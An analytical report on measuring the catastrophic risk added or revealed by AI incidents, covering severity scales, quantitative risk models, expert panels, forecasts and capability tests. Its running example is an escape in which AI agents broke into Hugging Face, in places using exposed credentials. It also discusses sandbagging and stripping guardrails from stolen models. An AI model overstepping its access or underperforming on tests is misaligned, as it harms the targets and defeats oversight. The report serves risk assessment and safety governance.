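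Gomez and colleagues compared actual with potential harm for a database that a platform for AI agents had left exposed. The actual harm was 2 or 3 on a five-point scale, but it could have been 4 or 5 if someone had exploited the exposure. The case met their near-miss test and triggered an alert. But their scheme discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, even though they describe the plot as a near miss.

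Other scales deal with loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) has three degrees that differ in severity and persistence: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (February 2026) has warning levels from 0 to 5, based mostly on how widespread the worrying behaviour is. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research, and Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use. IST put the summer's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, at Level 2.

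People could disagree about how to apply IST's levels. The description of Level 4 includes widespread incidents, measurable harm, strategic concealment and three or more warning signs in a single case. IST found three signs in the British case: deception, manipulation and unauthorised acquisition of resources. It did not rate the case Level 4, so it presumably requires more than one of these conditions.

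METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) has the scale closest to counting safeguards. Its four tiers grade how far an agent overstepped its task and how much it deceived people, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop it. METR concluded that routine monitoring, if applied, could have caught all 44 incidents in its collection. A rater still has to check whether anyone was monitoring the agent, because the tier describes the agent's behaviour and not the safeguards around it.

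There is little evidence on whether raters agree. ICAO considers the airline method far less subjective than an ordinary risk matrix but cites no measurements. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), researchers independently coded a random 150 of 1,331 AI incidents involving children. Before discussing their answers, they reached acceptable agreement on the category of harm but only moderate agreement on which incidents to flag as worst cases. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compared human raters with an AI rater, but its agreement figures cover whether an incident matched a topic, not how severe it was.

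AI raters can agree closely and still be wrong. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades an agent's worst action from L0 (nothing harmful) to L6 (a chain of escalating actions, such as sending data to an outsider and then deleting the record). A panel of leading AI models mostly reproduced the ranking that a fixed rule had computed from the agents' logs. But the models all had trouble recognizing these chains, so adding more models to the panel would not have fixed the error.

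## Estimating the probabilities with risk models and expert panels

A grid can rank events, but added risk and revealed risk are probabilities that someone has to estimate. Nuclear analysts can calculate such probabilities for reactors because they agree on the main paths to core damage, have counted how often pumps and valves fail, and deal mostly with causes of failure that don't adapt to repairs.

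People who study AI have none of these advantages. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, finds few step-by-step accounts of how AI systems could get from their current abilities to a catastrophe. The paper maps paths for six kinds of catastrophe, but its flowcharts don't include probabilities. Data on failure rates are just as scarce, because no AI catastrophe has happened and, according to Jackson and colleagues, the near misses that could be used instead are poorly documented.

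Attackers and defenders also react to each other, so an estimate of how often attackers get past a safeguard can be out of date within months.

### A risk model for cyberattacks

The most detailed attempt so far comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start by choosing scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method. Cyberattacks alone offer 560 combinations, so they keep a few that are common, plausible or likely to change with AI. For each scenario they estimate four factors:

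Expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success per attempt) × damage per success

An earlier pilot used a scenario in which a criminal group sends targeted phishing emails to a large company, installs malware, spreads through the network, and steals data or demands a ransom. Suppose 50 groups each make four attempts a year. The phishing works 20% of the time, the malware then works 25% of the time, and the group then gets what it wants 40% of the time. Each attempt has a 2% chance of success, so 200 attempts produce an average of four successful attacks a year. If each causes $20 million in damage, the expected damage is $80 million a year. Only the 25% comes from the pilot, and the other numbers are invented.

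The analysts first use statistics and past cases to estimate every factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They estimate the factors again for attackers who have an AI model of a given ability. To connect this second estimate to test results, they ask experts what an attacker could do with a model that can reliably solve a particular test task but nothing harder.

In the pilot, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), experts answered this question for the malware step, using tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. Without AI, the step succeeded 25% of the time. Experts estimated that this would rise to 30–35% with the models of early 2025 and to 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole set. In the example above, a rise from 25% to 35% would increase the expected damage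 from $80 million to $112 million, and a rise to 65% would increase it to $208 million. AI might also attract more attackers or let each one make more attempts, so the full method estimates those factors separately.

Experts give a best guess and a range for each factor, and the analysts fit a probability curve to each set of answers. A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's curves, multiplies the values and repeats the process many times. The analysts can then estimate, for instance, how likely the annual damage is to exceed $100 million. Each round uses only one expert's curves because someone who expects more attackers may also expect weaker defences, and mixing answers from different experts would lose that connection.

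Multiplying the best guesses can give an answer that is far too low, though it would be simpler. For quantities such as damage, the analysts use a curve with a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b. The mean of this curve is (a + 4m + b)/6. If an attack most likely costs $5 million but could cost anything from $1 million to $100 million, the mean is about $20 million, four times the best guess.

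This method isn't well suited to the single disasters that SB 53 covers. A thousand attacks that each cost $1 million add up to $1 billion, but none of them is a catastrophe under the law. The ranges also describe uncertainty about the average attack, not the full variation between attacks. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably understates the risk when a few extreme cases cause much of the damage, and recommend modelling those cases separately.

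Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. In seven of them, the best AI available at the time raised the estimated risk. The paper nevertheless recommends against using its exact numbers for decisions.

### Steps that depend on each other

Successes at different steps of an attack can share a cause, as pump failures can, because skilled attackers tend to succeed at every step. Suppose an attack has five steps, and attackers succeed at each one half the time on average. If all attackers are equally skilled, about 3% of attacks get through. If half are experts who succeed 90% of the time at each step and half are novices who succeed 10% of the time, the average is still 50%, but about 30% of attacks get through.

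The cyber models deal with part of this problem by using the chance of success at each step given success at the step before. In the example, that chance would be 82% at the second step, because most of the attackers who got past the first are experts. But the models leave out some other connections between factors. For example, an attack that is more likely to work should attract more attackers. As Jackson and colleagues note, a model with five factors has ten pairs that might be connected, and one with ten factors has 45. Estimating every connection could introduce more uncertainty than it removes.

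Like event trees, the models miss paths that nobody listed. Jackson and colleagues report that this is why participants in a workshop of 22 experts saw many current methods as estimating a lower bound on risk. A lower bound can show that risk is above a threshold but not that it is below one, so a company that wants to argue that an event was harmless needs a different kind of estimate.

### Running the model with and without the event

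SaferAI compares attackers with AI to attackers without it. To estimate added risk, an assessor would instead run the risk model with and without the event, keeping today's AI in both runs. To estimate revealed risk, the two runs would differ only in what the assessor knows.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, runs a six-factor model twice in this way, but for a new AI ability rather than an incident. If AI added 10 percentage points to the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, the estimated annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, with high uncertainty.

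Some of the errors in such a model cancel when an assessor subtracts one run from the other. Suppose a leak gives attackers a better hacking tool. Without it, they make ten attempts a year on a certain kind of target. They get in 10% of the time, reach the control system in 5% of those cases and cause a catastrophe 2% of the times they reach it, so the risk is about 10 in 10,000 a year. With the tool, they get in 15% of the time and then reach the control system 10% of the time, which raises the risk to about 30 in 10,000. All other paths to catastrophe add 50 in 10,000 with or without the tool.

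| What is actually true | Risk without the leak, per 10,000 | Risk with the leak, per 10,000 | Added risk, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every estimate is right | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| The other paths are twice as dangerous | 110 | 130 | 20 |
| Reaching the control system leads to catastrophe 4% of the time, not 2% | 70 | 110 | 40 |
| The tool helps attackers get in but not reach the control system | 60 | 65 | 5 |

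A mistake about the risk from other paths cancels out of the difference between the two runs. A mistake about the final step doubles the added risk, because both runs multiply by that step's probability, but the leak still triples the risk on its own path. A mistake about what the tool does doesn't cancel at all. Experts should spend most of their time on how the event changed each step, and much less on the risk from paths it didn't affect.

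The computer also has to use the same random draws in both runs. The uncertainty in a difference follows from a standard formula:

Variance of the difference = variance with the event + variance without it − 2 × covariance

If two runs each have a standard deviation of 30 in 10,000 and their draws are unrelated, the difference between the runs has a standard deviation of about 42 in 10,000. If the runs have a correlation of 0.9, that standard deviation falls to about 13 in 10,000.

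### Getting estimates from experts

Both the pilot and the nine-scenario study got their estimates through a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Experts answer alone, compare their reasons, and revise their answers privately. Analysts then combine the answers without requiring the experts to agree.

A panel needs a precise question. During the pilot, experts asked how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve a task every time or only once. The analysts later discarded the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question. "Did the escape raise catastrophic risk?" would cause much more confusion. A usable version would give a date, a threshold and a baseline. For example, the panel could be asked, "What is the probability that, before the end of 2028, a single incident involving this developer's models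 kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage?" For the baseline, it would then answer the same question for a world in which the sandbox had held.

Experts write down their first estimates before they see anyone else's, so that the first or most senior speaker doesn't set the range for everyone. In SaferAI's full method, they give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is supposed to reduce overconfidence.

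The discussion can correct obvious outliers. For the easiest task in the pilot, one expert first estimated 75%, while the other six estimated between 25% and 35%. After the discussion, that expert's estimate was 30%.

Discussion can also lead a group to agree on an estimate that another group would reject. The pilot split its experts into two groups, and their final answers for the fourth task differed widely. Three members of one group began at 40%, 55% and 60% and ended at 55%, 60% and 60%. In the other group, the two members who answered each ended at 33%. The first group thought that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. The second thought that puzzles are too tidy to show whether a model can help with real malware. The average of the five answers is 48%, which no expert gave as a final answer. With a single panel, the analysts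 would have seen a narrow range and might have mistaken the agreement for evidence that the estimate was accurate.

For rare events, a panel's estimate can depend more on how analysts combine the answers than on anything said in the discussion. If five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, the median is 0.3% and the mean is 2.3%. The mean comes almost entirely from the most worried expert's answer, which could drop to 1% without changing the median. There are arguments for using either, but whoever runs the panel should choose before seeing the answers.

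Good panels are also slow and hard to recruit. For the nine-scenario study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. These experts covered only one of the scenarios, and each had to give about 50 estimates with ranges and reasons. Some of the answers looked careless. For example, one expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the figure the study had supplied for attackers without it.

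For the remaining scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. On the scenario that the human experts had also judged, the model's probability estimates were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Together, these differences could make the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk more than ten times as large as the model's.

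Jackson and colleagues warn that using simulated experts risks circularity, because the estimates come from the same kind of system that the assessor is trying to judge. A company with 15 days to report an incident would still be tempted to use them. If a model has escaped, using that model to simulate the experts would be an especially poor choice.

Planting false estimates is an easy way to test whether a human reviewer is paying attention. Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them, and the expert objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one person and doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

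### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

An equal-weight average gives the worst judge on a panel as much influence as the best. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised an alternative, usually called the classical model, which weights experts by how well they answer "seed" questions. The analysts know the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts don't.

For each question, an expert gives a low, middle and high figure, judging that the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the low one, an equal chance of being above or below the middle one, and a 5% chance of being above the high one. Over 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should expect one true answer below the low figure, nine between the low and middle, nine between the middle and high, and one above the high. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would,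 by chance, miss this pattern by at least as much as the real expert did. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can capture the true answer with a very wide one. The analysts multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight, and they can give zero weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cutoff.

In this invented example, three experts estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and their ranges are equally narrow.

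| Expert | True answers outside the expert's range | Calibration score | Weight | Estimate, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 20 | 0.97 | 61% | 2 |
| B | 4 of 20 | 0.62 | 39% | 5 |
| C | 11 of 20 | 0.00001 | 0% | 40 |

The panel's estimate is about 16 in 10,000 with equal weights and about 3 in 10,000 with Cooke's weights. Expert C might still be right about the catastrophe. Cooke's method assumes that people who are overconfident about things we can check are also overconfident about things we can't.

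That assumption is more plausible when the seed questions resemble the real one. For an AI escape, the seed questions might be about how many tasks a model solved in an unpublished test, or how long a company took to notice an earlier intrusion. But these questions cover common events with quick answers, and someone who answers them well may not be good at judging a disaster that has never happened.

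### Forecasts of epidemic risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has come closest to measuring how much a new fact about AI changes experts' estimates of catastrophic risk. Its study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters, most of them "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments). Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without any assumption about AI and then under several assumptions about it.

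| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protection against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. For someone who held the median views, this news alone should have raised the estimate from near 0.3% towards 1.5%, and that increase would be revealed risk.

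But the difference between 0.3% and 1.5% may overstate the effect of the ability itself, because an expert who imagines AI matching virologists may also imagine faster AI progress in general and raise the estimate for that reason too. We also can't use the safeguard figures to estimate the risk if a leak removed the protection against jailbreaks but left the screening in place, because the 0.4% estimate is for both safeguards together.

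A later survey tested the approach against a real result. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use mid-2025 language models. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three main tasks.

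| Group of novices | Superforecasters' median | Virologists' median | Median of all 77 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 8% | 30% | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and language models | 16% | 40% | 27% | 5.2% |

Before they saw the results, the forecasters gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Three months later, after learning the results, 65 of them gave a new estimate. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The new median was 0.2%.

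The survey also asked the forecasters how their estimate would change if a repeat of the trial with newer models came out differently. If 25% of novices with language models succeeded and only 5% of those without, the median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. If half of the novices succeeded, it would be 1.3%. A fivefold advantage in the laboratory would therefore roughly double their estimate, which gives a rough check on whether the forecasters were consistent. The real success rate with language models was about a fifth of what they had predicted, so by the same rule their estimate should have fallen by about half. It fell by a third, which is reasonably close.

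A panel could judge an AI event in the same way if its members had recorded their risk estimates before it happened. Each member would give three numbers: the risk they estimated before the event, the risk now, and what the risk would be now if the event had not happened but everything learned from it were still known. If an expert's answers were 1, 6 and 5 in 10,000, the event added 1 in 10,000 to the risk and revealed another 4 in 10,000. A company that asks for the first number only after an escape will probably get an answer biased by hindsight.

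Individual estimates varied widely around the medians. In the first round of the later survey, a quarter of forecasters put the risk of an outbreak at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. In an earlier tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, superforecasters and biorisk experts differed by up to a factor of 100 on some questions, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. If a forecaster who put the risk at 0.005% and another who put it at 1% agreed that an event had doubled it, their estimates of how much risk the event added would still differ 200-fold.

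The range narrowed considerably in the second round, after participants had seen the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Some of this agreement was probably justified, because the trial provided evidence. But seeing other people's forecasts can narrow the range even when nobody has learned anything about viruses.

### The objection that the numbers are falsely precise

Gaps this large make it reasonable to ask whether anyone should put a number on an unprecedented catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues warn that a very detailed model can give a "false sense of accuracy" when its data are weak. A figure such as 3.7 in 10,000 looks like a measurement, and people may keep repeating it after forgetting the guesses behind it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) accepts that precise estimates are not always feasible or appropriate.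 It points to the UK's National Risk Register, which places threats in broad bands of likelihood and impact.

The usual reply is that people who refuse to state a probability still act on one. Suppose that stopping a series of tests for a week would cost a company $2 million and remove the risk of a disaster that would cost $10 billion. If the company cares only about expected losses and carries on testing, it is acting as if the risk were below 2 in 10,000. Writing the number down adds no new assumption and lets other people dispute it. Murray and colleagues similarly argue that a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cyber damage is hard to refute, while a predicted tenfold increase looks wrong if the damage stays flat.

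I find this reply convincing as far as it goes, but it shows only that a judgement is unavoidable.

It doesn't show that the judgement should be given to two significant figures. If the company thinks the risk is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, it should stop the tests, because even the lowest risk in that range is high enough to justify stopping. If the range runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the estimate can't settle the question, and the company should say so instead of reporting the middle of the range. Rankings may still be useful when the numbers are unreliable. Jackson and colleagues observe that two models can disagree widely about expected damage and still agree on which safeguard would help most. This helps in choosing repairs but not in deciding whether an increase was material under SB 53.

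The argument about refuting predictions is also weaker for catastrophes than for ordinary cybercrime, which causes damage every year. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 99.9% if the annual risk is 1 in 1,000 and 99.99% if it is 1 in 10,000, so observing one such year barely helps to distinguish the two estimates.

### How well calibrated forecasts of rare events are

For the same reason, there is little direct evidence on whether forecasts of rare catastrophes are accurate. Nobody has 1,000 comparable catastrophes to ask forecasters about, and even that many would make a weak test. If forecasters gave each of 1,000 unrelated events a probability of 0.3%, about three should happen, but anything from none to seven would be unsurprising. A panel that was wrong by a factor of two could easily pass.

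Researchers can check forecasts of the steps that lead to a catastrophe, and the results so far are mixed. Experts predicted that AI would take at least several years longer than it did to match virologists on a test, but the later panel overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. An assessor therefore can't correct such forecasts by raising or lowering them all. Errors also compound across steps, so a model that overstates the probability of each of four steps by a factor of two overstates the final risk by a factor of 16.

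The laboratory survey also partly tests Cooke's idea. Parry and colleagues scored participants on 12 questions with known answers and picked out the best 15, ten of them superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. This group's median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all participants, and it fell to 0.10% after the results came out. Choosing the best forecasters therefore changed the estimate by less than a factor of two, which is small compared with the 200-fold gap between individuals. The survey can't establish that 0.18% is closer to the truth.

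## Testing what the AI system could have done

Many of the numbers in a risk model are guesses about what an AI system can do. A capability evaluation replaces some of those guesses with measurements. If a path to catastrophe involves an attack on a power company's network, testers can build a similar network, have the AI system attack it and count how often it completes each stage.

The count supplies only part of the probability, because somebody also has to attempt the step:

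P(step happens) = P(someone attempts it) × P(it succeeds | someone attempts it)

The "someone" may be a thief, a customer or the AI system itself. A capability evaluation estimates the second factor.

### Designing the test

Testers should use the exact version of the model that took part in the event. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran an internal research model, so testing GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that the rest ran, gives only weak evidence of what most of the agents could have done. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien suggest that Congress ask whether OpenAI uses the same versions internally for other purposes. If it does, the test results also help assess a risk that is still present.

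Which safeguards to switch off depends on who has the model. A thief can train a model to stop refusing. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, called removing the guardrails from an open model "trivial" in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). So after a leak, testers should train the refusals away themselves, because switching off the outer filters leaves some of the protection in place. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that this worked on open models for proteins but would not necessarily survive further training. After an escape, it makes sense to test twice, once with the safeguards the agents had and once with those on customers' copies.

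Testers also have to work as hard as a determined attacker would. The consultancy Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and keeps it on task, then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) warns that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk". AISI showed that raising the usual cap on an agent's computing also changes both its measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve.

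Realistic defences are harder to specify because real defenders vary so much. In August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said its own hackers had used the same methods against two infrastructure organisations at once and taken over the Windows domain, which controls accounts and access, at both. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that staff at one organisation pulled infected machines off the network within 20 minutes, while nobody at the other responded. A test with one level of defence therefore measures the risk for only one kind of target. If the most likely targets ignore their alerts, an undefended test network is fairly realistic.

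Finally, a test for added risk needs a comparison group that uses the best alternative to the stolen or escaped model. The choice of alternative can change the result severalfold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines one level of biological ability by how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Suppose novices complete a task 5% of the time with those tools, 15% with the best model that anyone can download today and 18% with a stolen model. The stolen model raises the success rate by 13 percentage points over the 2021 tools but by only three over the downloadable model, and only those three are due to the theft. A fixed baseline is useful for tracking models over the years but wrong for judging an incident.

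### The UK institute's network tests

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber agency, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier networks, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted weak path for models to find. AISI published the results on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The times and costs below come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

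| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

*OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

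Twelve successes in twelve independent runs imply a true success rate of at least 78%, at 95% confidence. That rate applies only to this network under these conditions, some of which helped the models. AISI had disabled the cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The safeguards matter little for a stolen copy, since a thief would remove them, but the other two conditions matter for any attacker.

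An assessor can estimate how the steps missing from the test would change the result. Suppose an attacker can get equivalent starting access at one company in five, and defenders then stop half of the attacks. Even if the model never fails at the rest, it would succeed at only one company in ten. But at $168 a run, attacking 20 such companies would cost less than $3,400 and would succeed at two of them on average. An attacker who can afford many attempts can therefore overcome much of the difficulty the test left out, unless causing a catastrophe requires one particular target.

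Success rates were lower in other tests. The security company Irregular tested how well GPT-6 Astra could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on "Easy" challenges, 30% on "Medium" and 39% on "Hard", compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved an "Elite" challenge. The labels may not track what is hard for an AI, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones. Still, using "12 of 12" as the success rate for every hacking step in a risk model would overstate the risk.

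### A trial of help with laboratory work

For biological risks, the important question is often how much a model helps a person. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the randomised Active Site trial whose results the forecasters had overestimated. The AI group could choose among leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

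The novices worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
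|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Grew cells successfully, among regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The first row is weak evidence that AI doesn't help. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's completion rate to 2.6 times that rate. Even ten successes with AI against five without would not have been statistically significant.

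Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the data from all five tasks in the trial, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.6. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. For completing all three core tasks, they estimated a factor of 1.3. Applying the 1.4 to each core task and multiplying would wrongly give a factor of almost three.

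Such modest help is surprising given the models' test scores. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI beat both novices with only the internet and experts on biology tasks done at a computer. These results are consistent with the laboratory findings, because in the laboratory the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. An assessor who has only computer-based results should expect AI to help less with the physical steps, though how much less is unknown.

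The trial needs adjusting before anyone uses it to judge a leak. Its models date from mid-2025, and a thief may already have laboratory skills. The comparison group had no AI, so the trial measured the whole contribution of AI. To measure what one stolen model adds, one group would have to use that model and the other the best public model.

### The incident as an unplanned test

An incident is also an unplanned capability test. Unlike Zero Energy, the attack on Hugging Face involved a real company with real defenders. The agents kept going for more than two days. The attack is direct evidence that AI agents could carry out one like it without human help.

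The attack is much weaker evidence of how often the agents would succeed. About 700 took part. If each had worked alone with a 0.5% chance of getting in, there would have been a 97% chance that at least one got in. They actually shared what they learned, so the attack shows what a large group can do but not what one agent can do. The group's ability may be the right thing to measure if a thief could afford to run as many copies.

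A success may also reflect a weak target. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems while under evaluation during the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. People also hear more about escapes that reach another company than about failed attempts, so an assessor should ask the developer how many attempts there were.

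An incident does not show the full extent of an AI system's abilities. The agents at Hugging Face were looking for information about a test and had no reason to find out how much damage they could do. Testers could test for further abilities by rebuilding the affected systems in a sealed environment, starting the same model from the point where the real agents stopped, and giving it a harmful goal. The model's success rate would help estimate the escalation probability, but testers would still need separate evidence of how likely the real agents were to adopt such a goal.

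### Whether the models had reached "Critical"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy, sorts models by dangerous ability, and "Critical" is the highest level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for hacking, either of which is enough:

- With no human help, the model can discover unknown flaws across a wide range of hardened critical systems and build working attacks on them, and the flaws must be "of all severity levels".
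- Starting from nothing more than a broad goal, the model can plan a "novel" attack on a "hardened" target and complete every stage of it.

Under the policy, OpenAI would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Several specialists argued in July that the models behind the attack had reached this level. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said that the unreleased model appeared to meet the criteria, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed on a plain reading, because the models had worked alone over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold works if the attack didn't cross it.

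Johnson also identified the first condition as a weak point in this case. It requires exploits of *all* severity levels, which might include flaws that give an attacker control of a computer's operating system, and it was unclear whether the attack had involved any that severe.

The second condition fits the attack better. The agents chose the target and planned the attack themselves, without even a high-level instruction to attack a company. It is unclear whether the target was "hardened" or the method "novel". Hugging Face's monitoring caught the intruders, but some of its credentials were exposed on the internet, and using stolen credentials is an old method.

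OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the level. In its July disclosure, OpenAI said it would take its findings to two internal safety bodies under the framework. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as "High", one level below Critical, and that it could not rule out Critical for a new model, Astra, which had played no part in the attack. On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level. This implies that OpenAI had not placed the July research model at that level, but OpenAI did not rate that model or give a reason in either statement.

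The Zero Energy results support part of OpenAI's position. AISI said they were consistent with a Critical rating for both Astra models, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failures fit a High rating. But AISI did not test the research model, which OpenAI had described as more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The specialists have a better argument than the one about wording. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI uses to comply with SB 53, has a top tier for hacking with almost the same definition as Critical. The framework says OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI did this with Astra in August. By the same standard, OpenAI would have to show that it could rule out Critical capability in the research model after the model had broken into a real company, and critics would not need to prove that capability.

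Some of the consequences followed anyway. OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks after the attack and did not restart one large training run until August 28. It was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A Critical rating would mostly reflect risk that the escape revealed rather than created, because the models were just as capable the day before.

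### Misreading a failure or a pass

A model may fail a test because the testers did not draw out its full ability, as Booz Allen's harness showed. Some models may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model can carry out an attack, and the model then fails a test. The failure lowers that chance to about 20% if a capable model would pass the test only 40% of the time, and to about 2% if a capable model would pass 95% of the time. Testers who report a failure should therefore say how much effort they made, and preferably show that the same set-up brings out the ability in a model known to have it.

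The *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on them. It also says that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous level of ability, which is hard to reconcile with a lower bound. Both claims can hold only if the test is much easier than the real task. A model that can't do an easy, necessary part of an attack after a serious effort probably can't do the whole attack. Failing a hard test is much weaker evidence of inability. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, yet it ran some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

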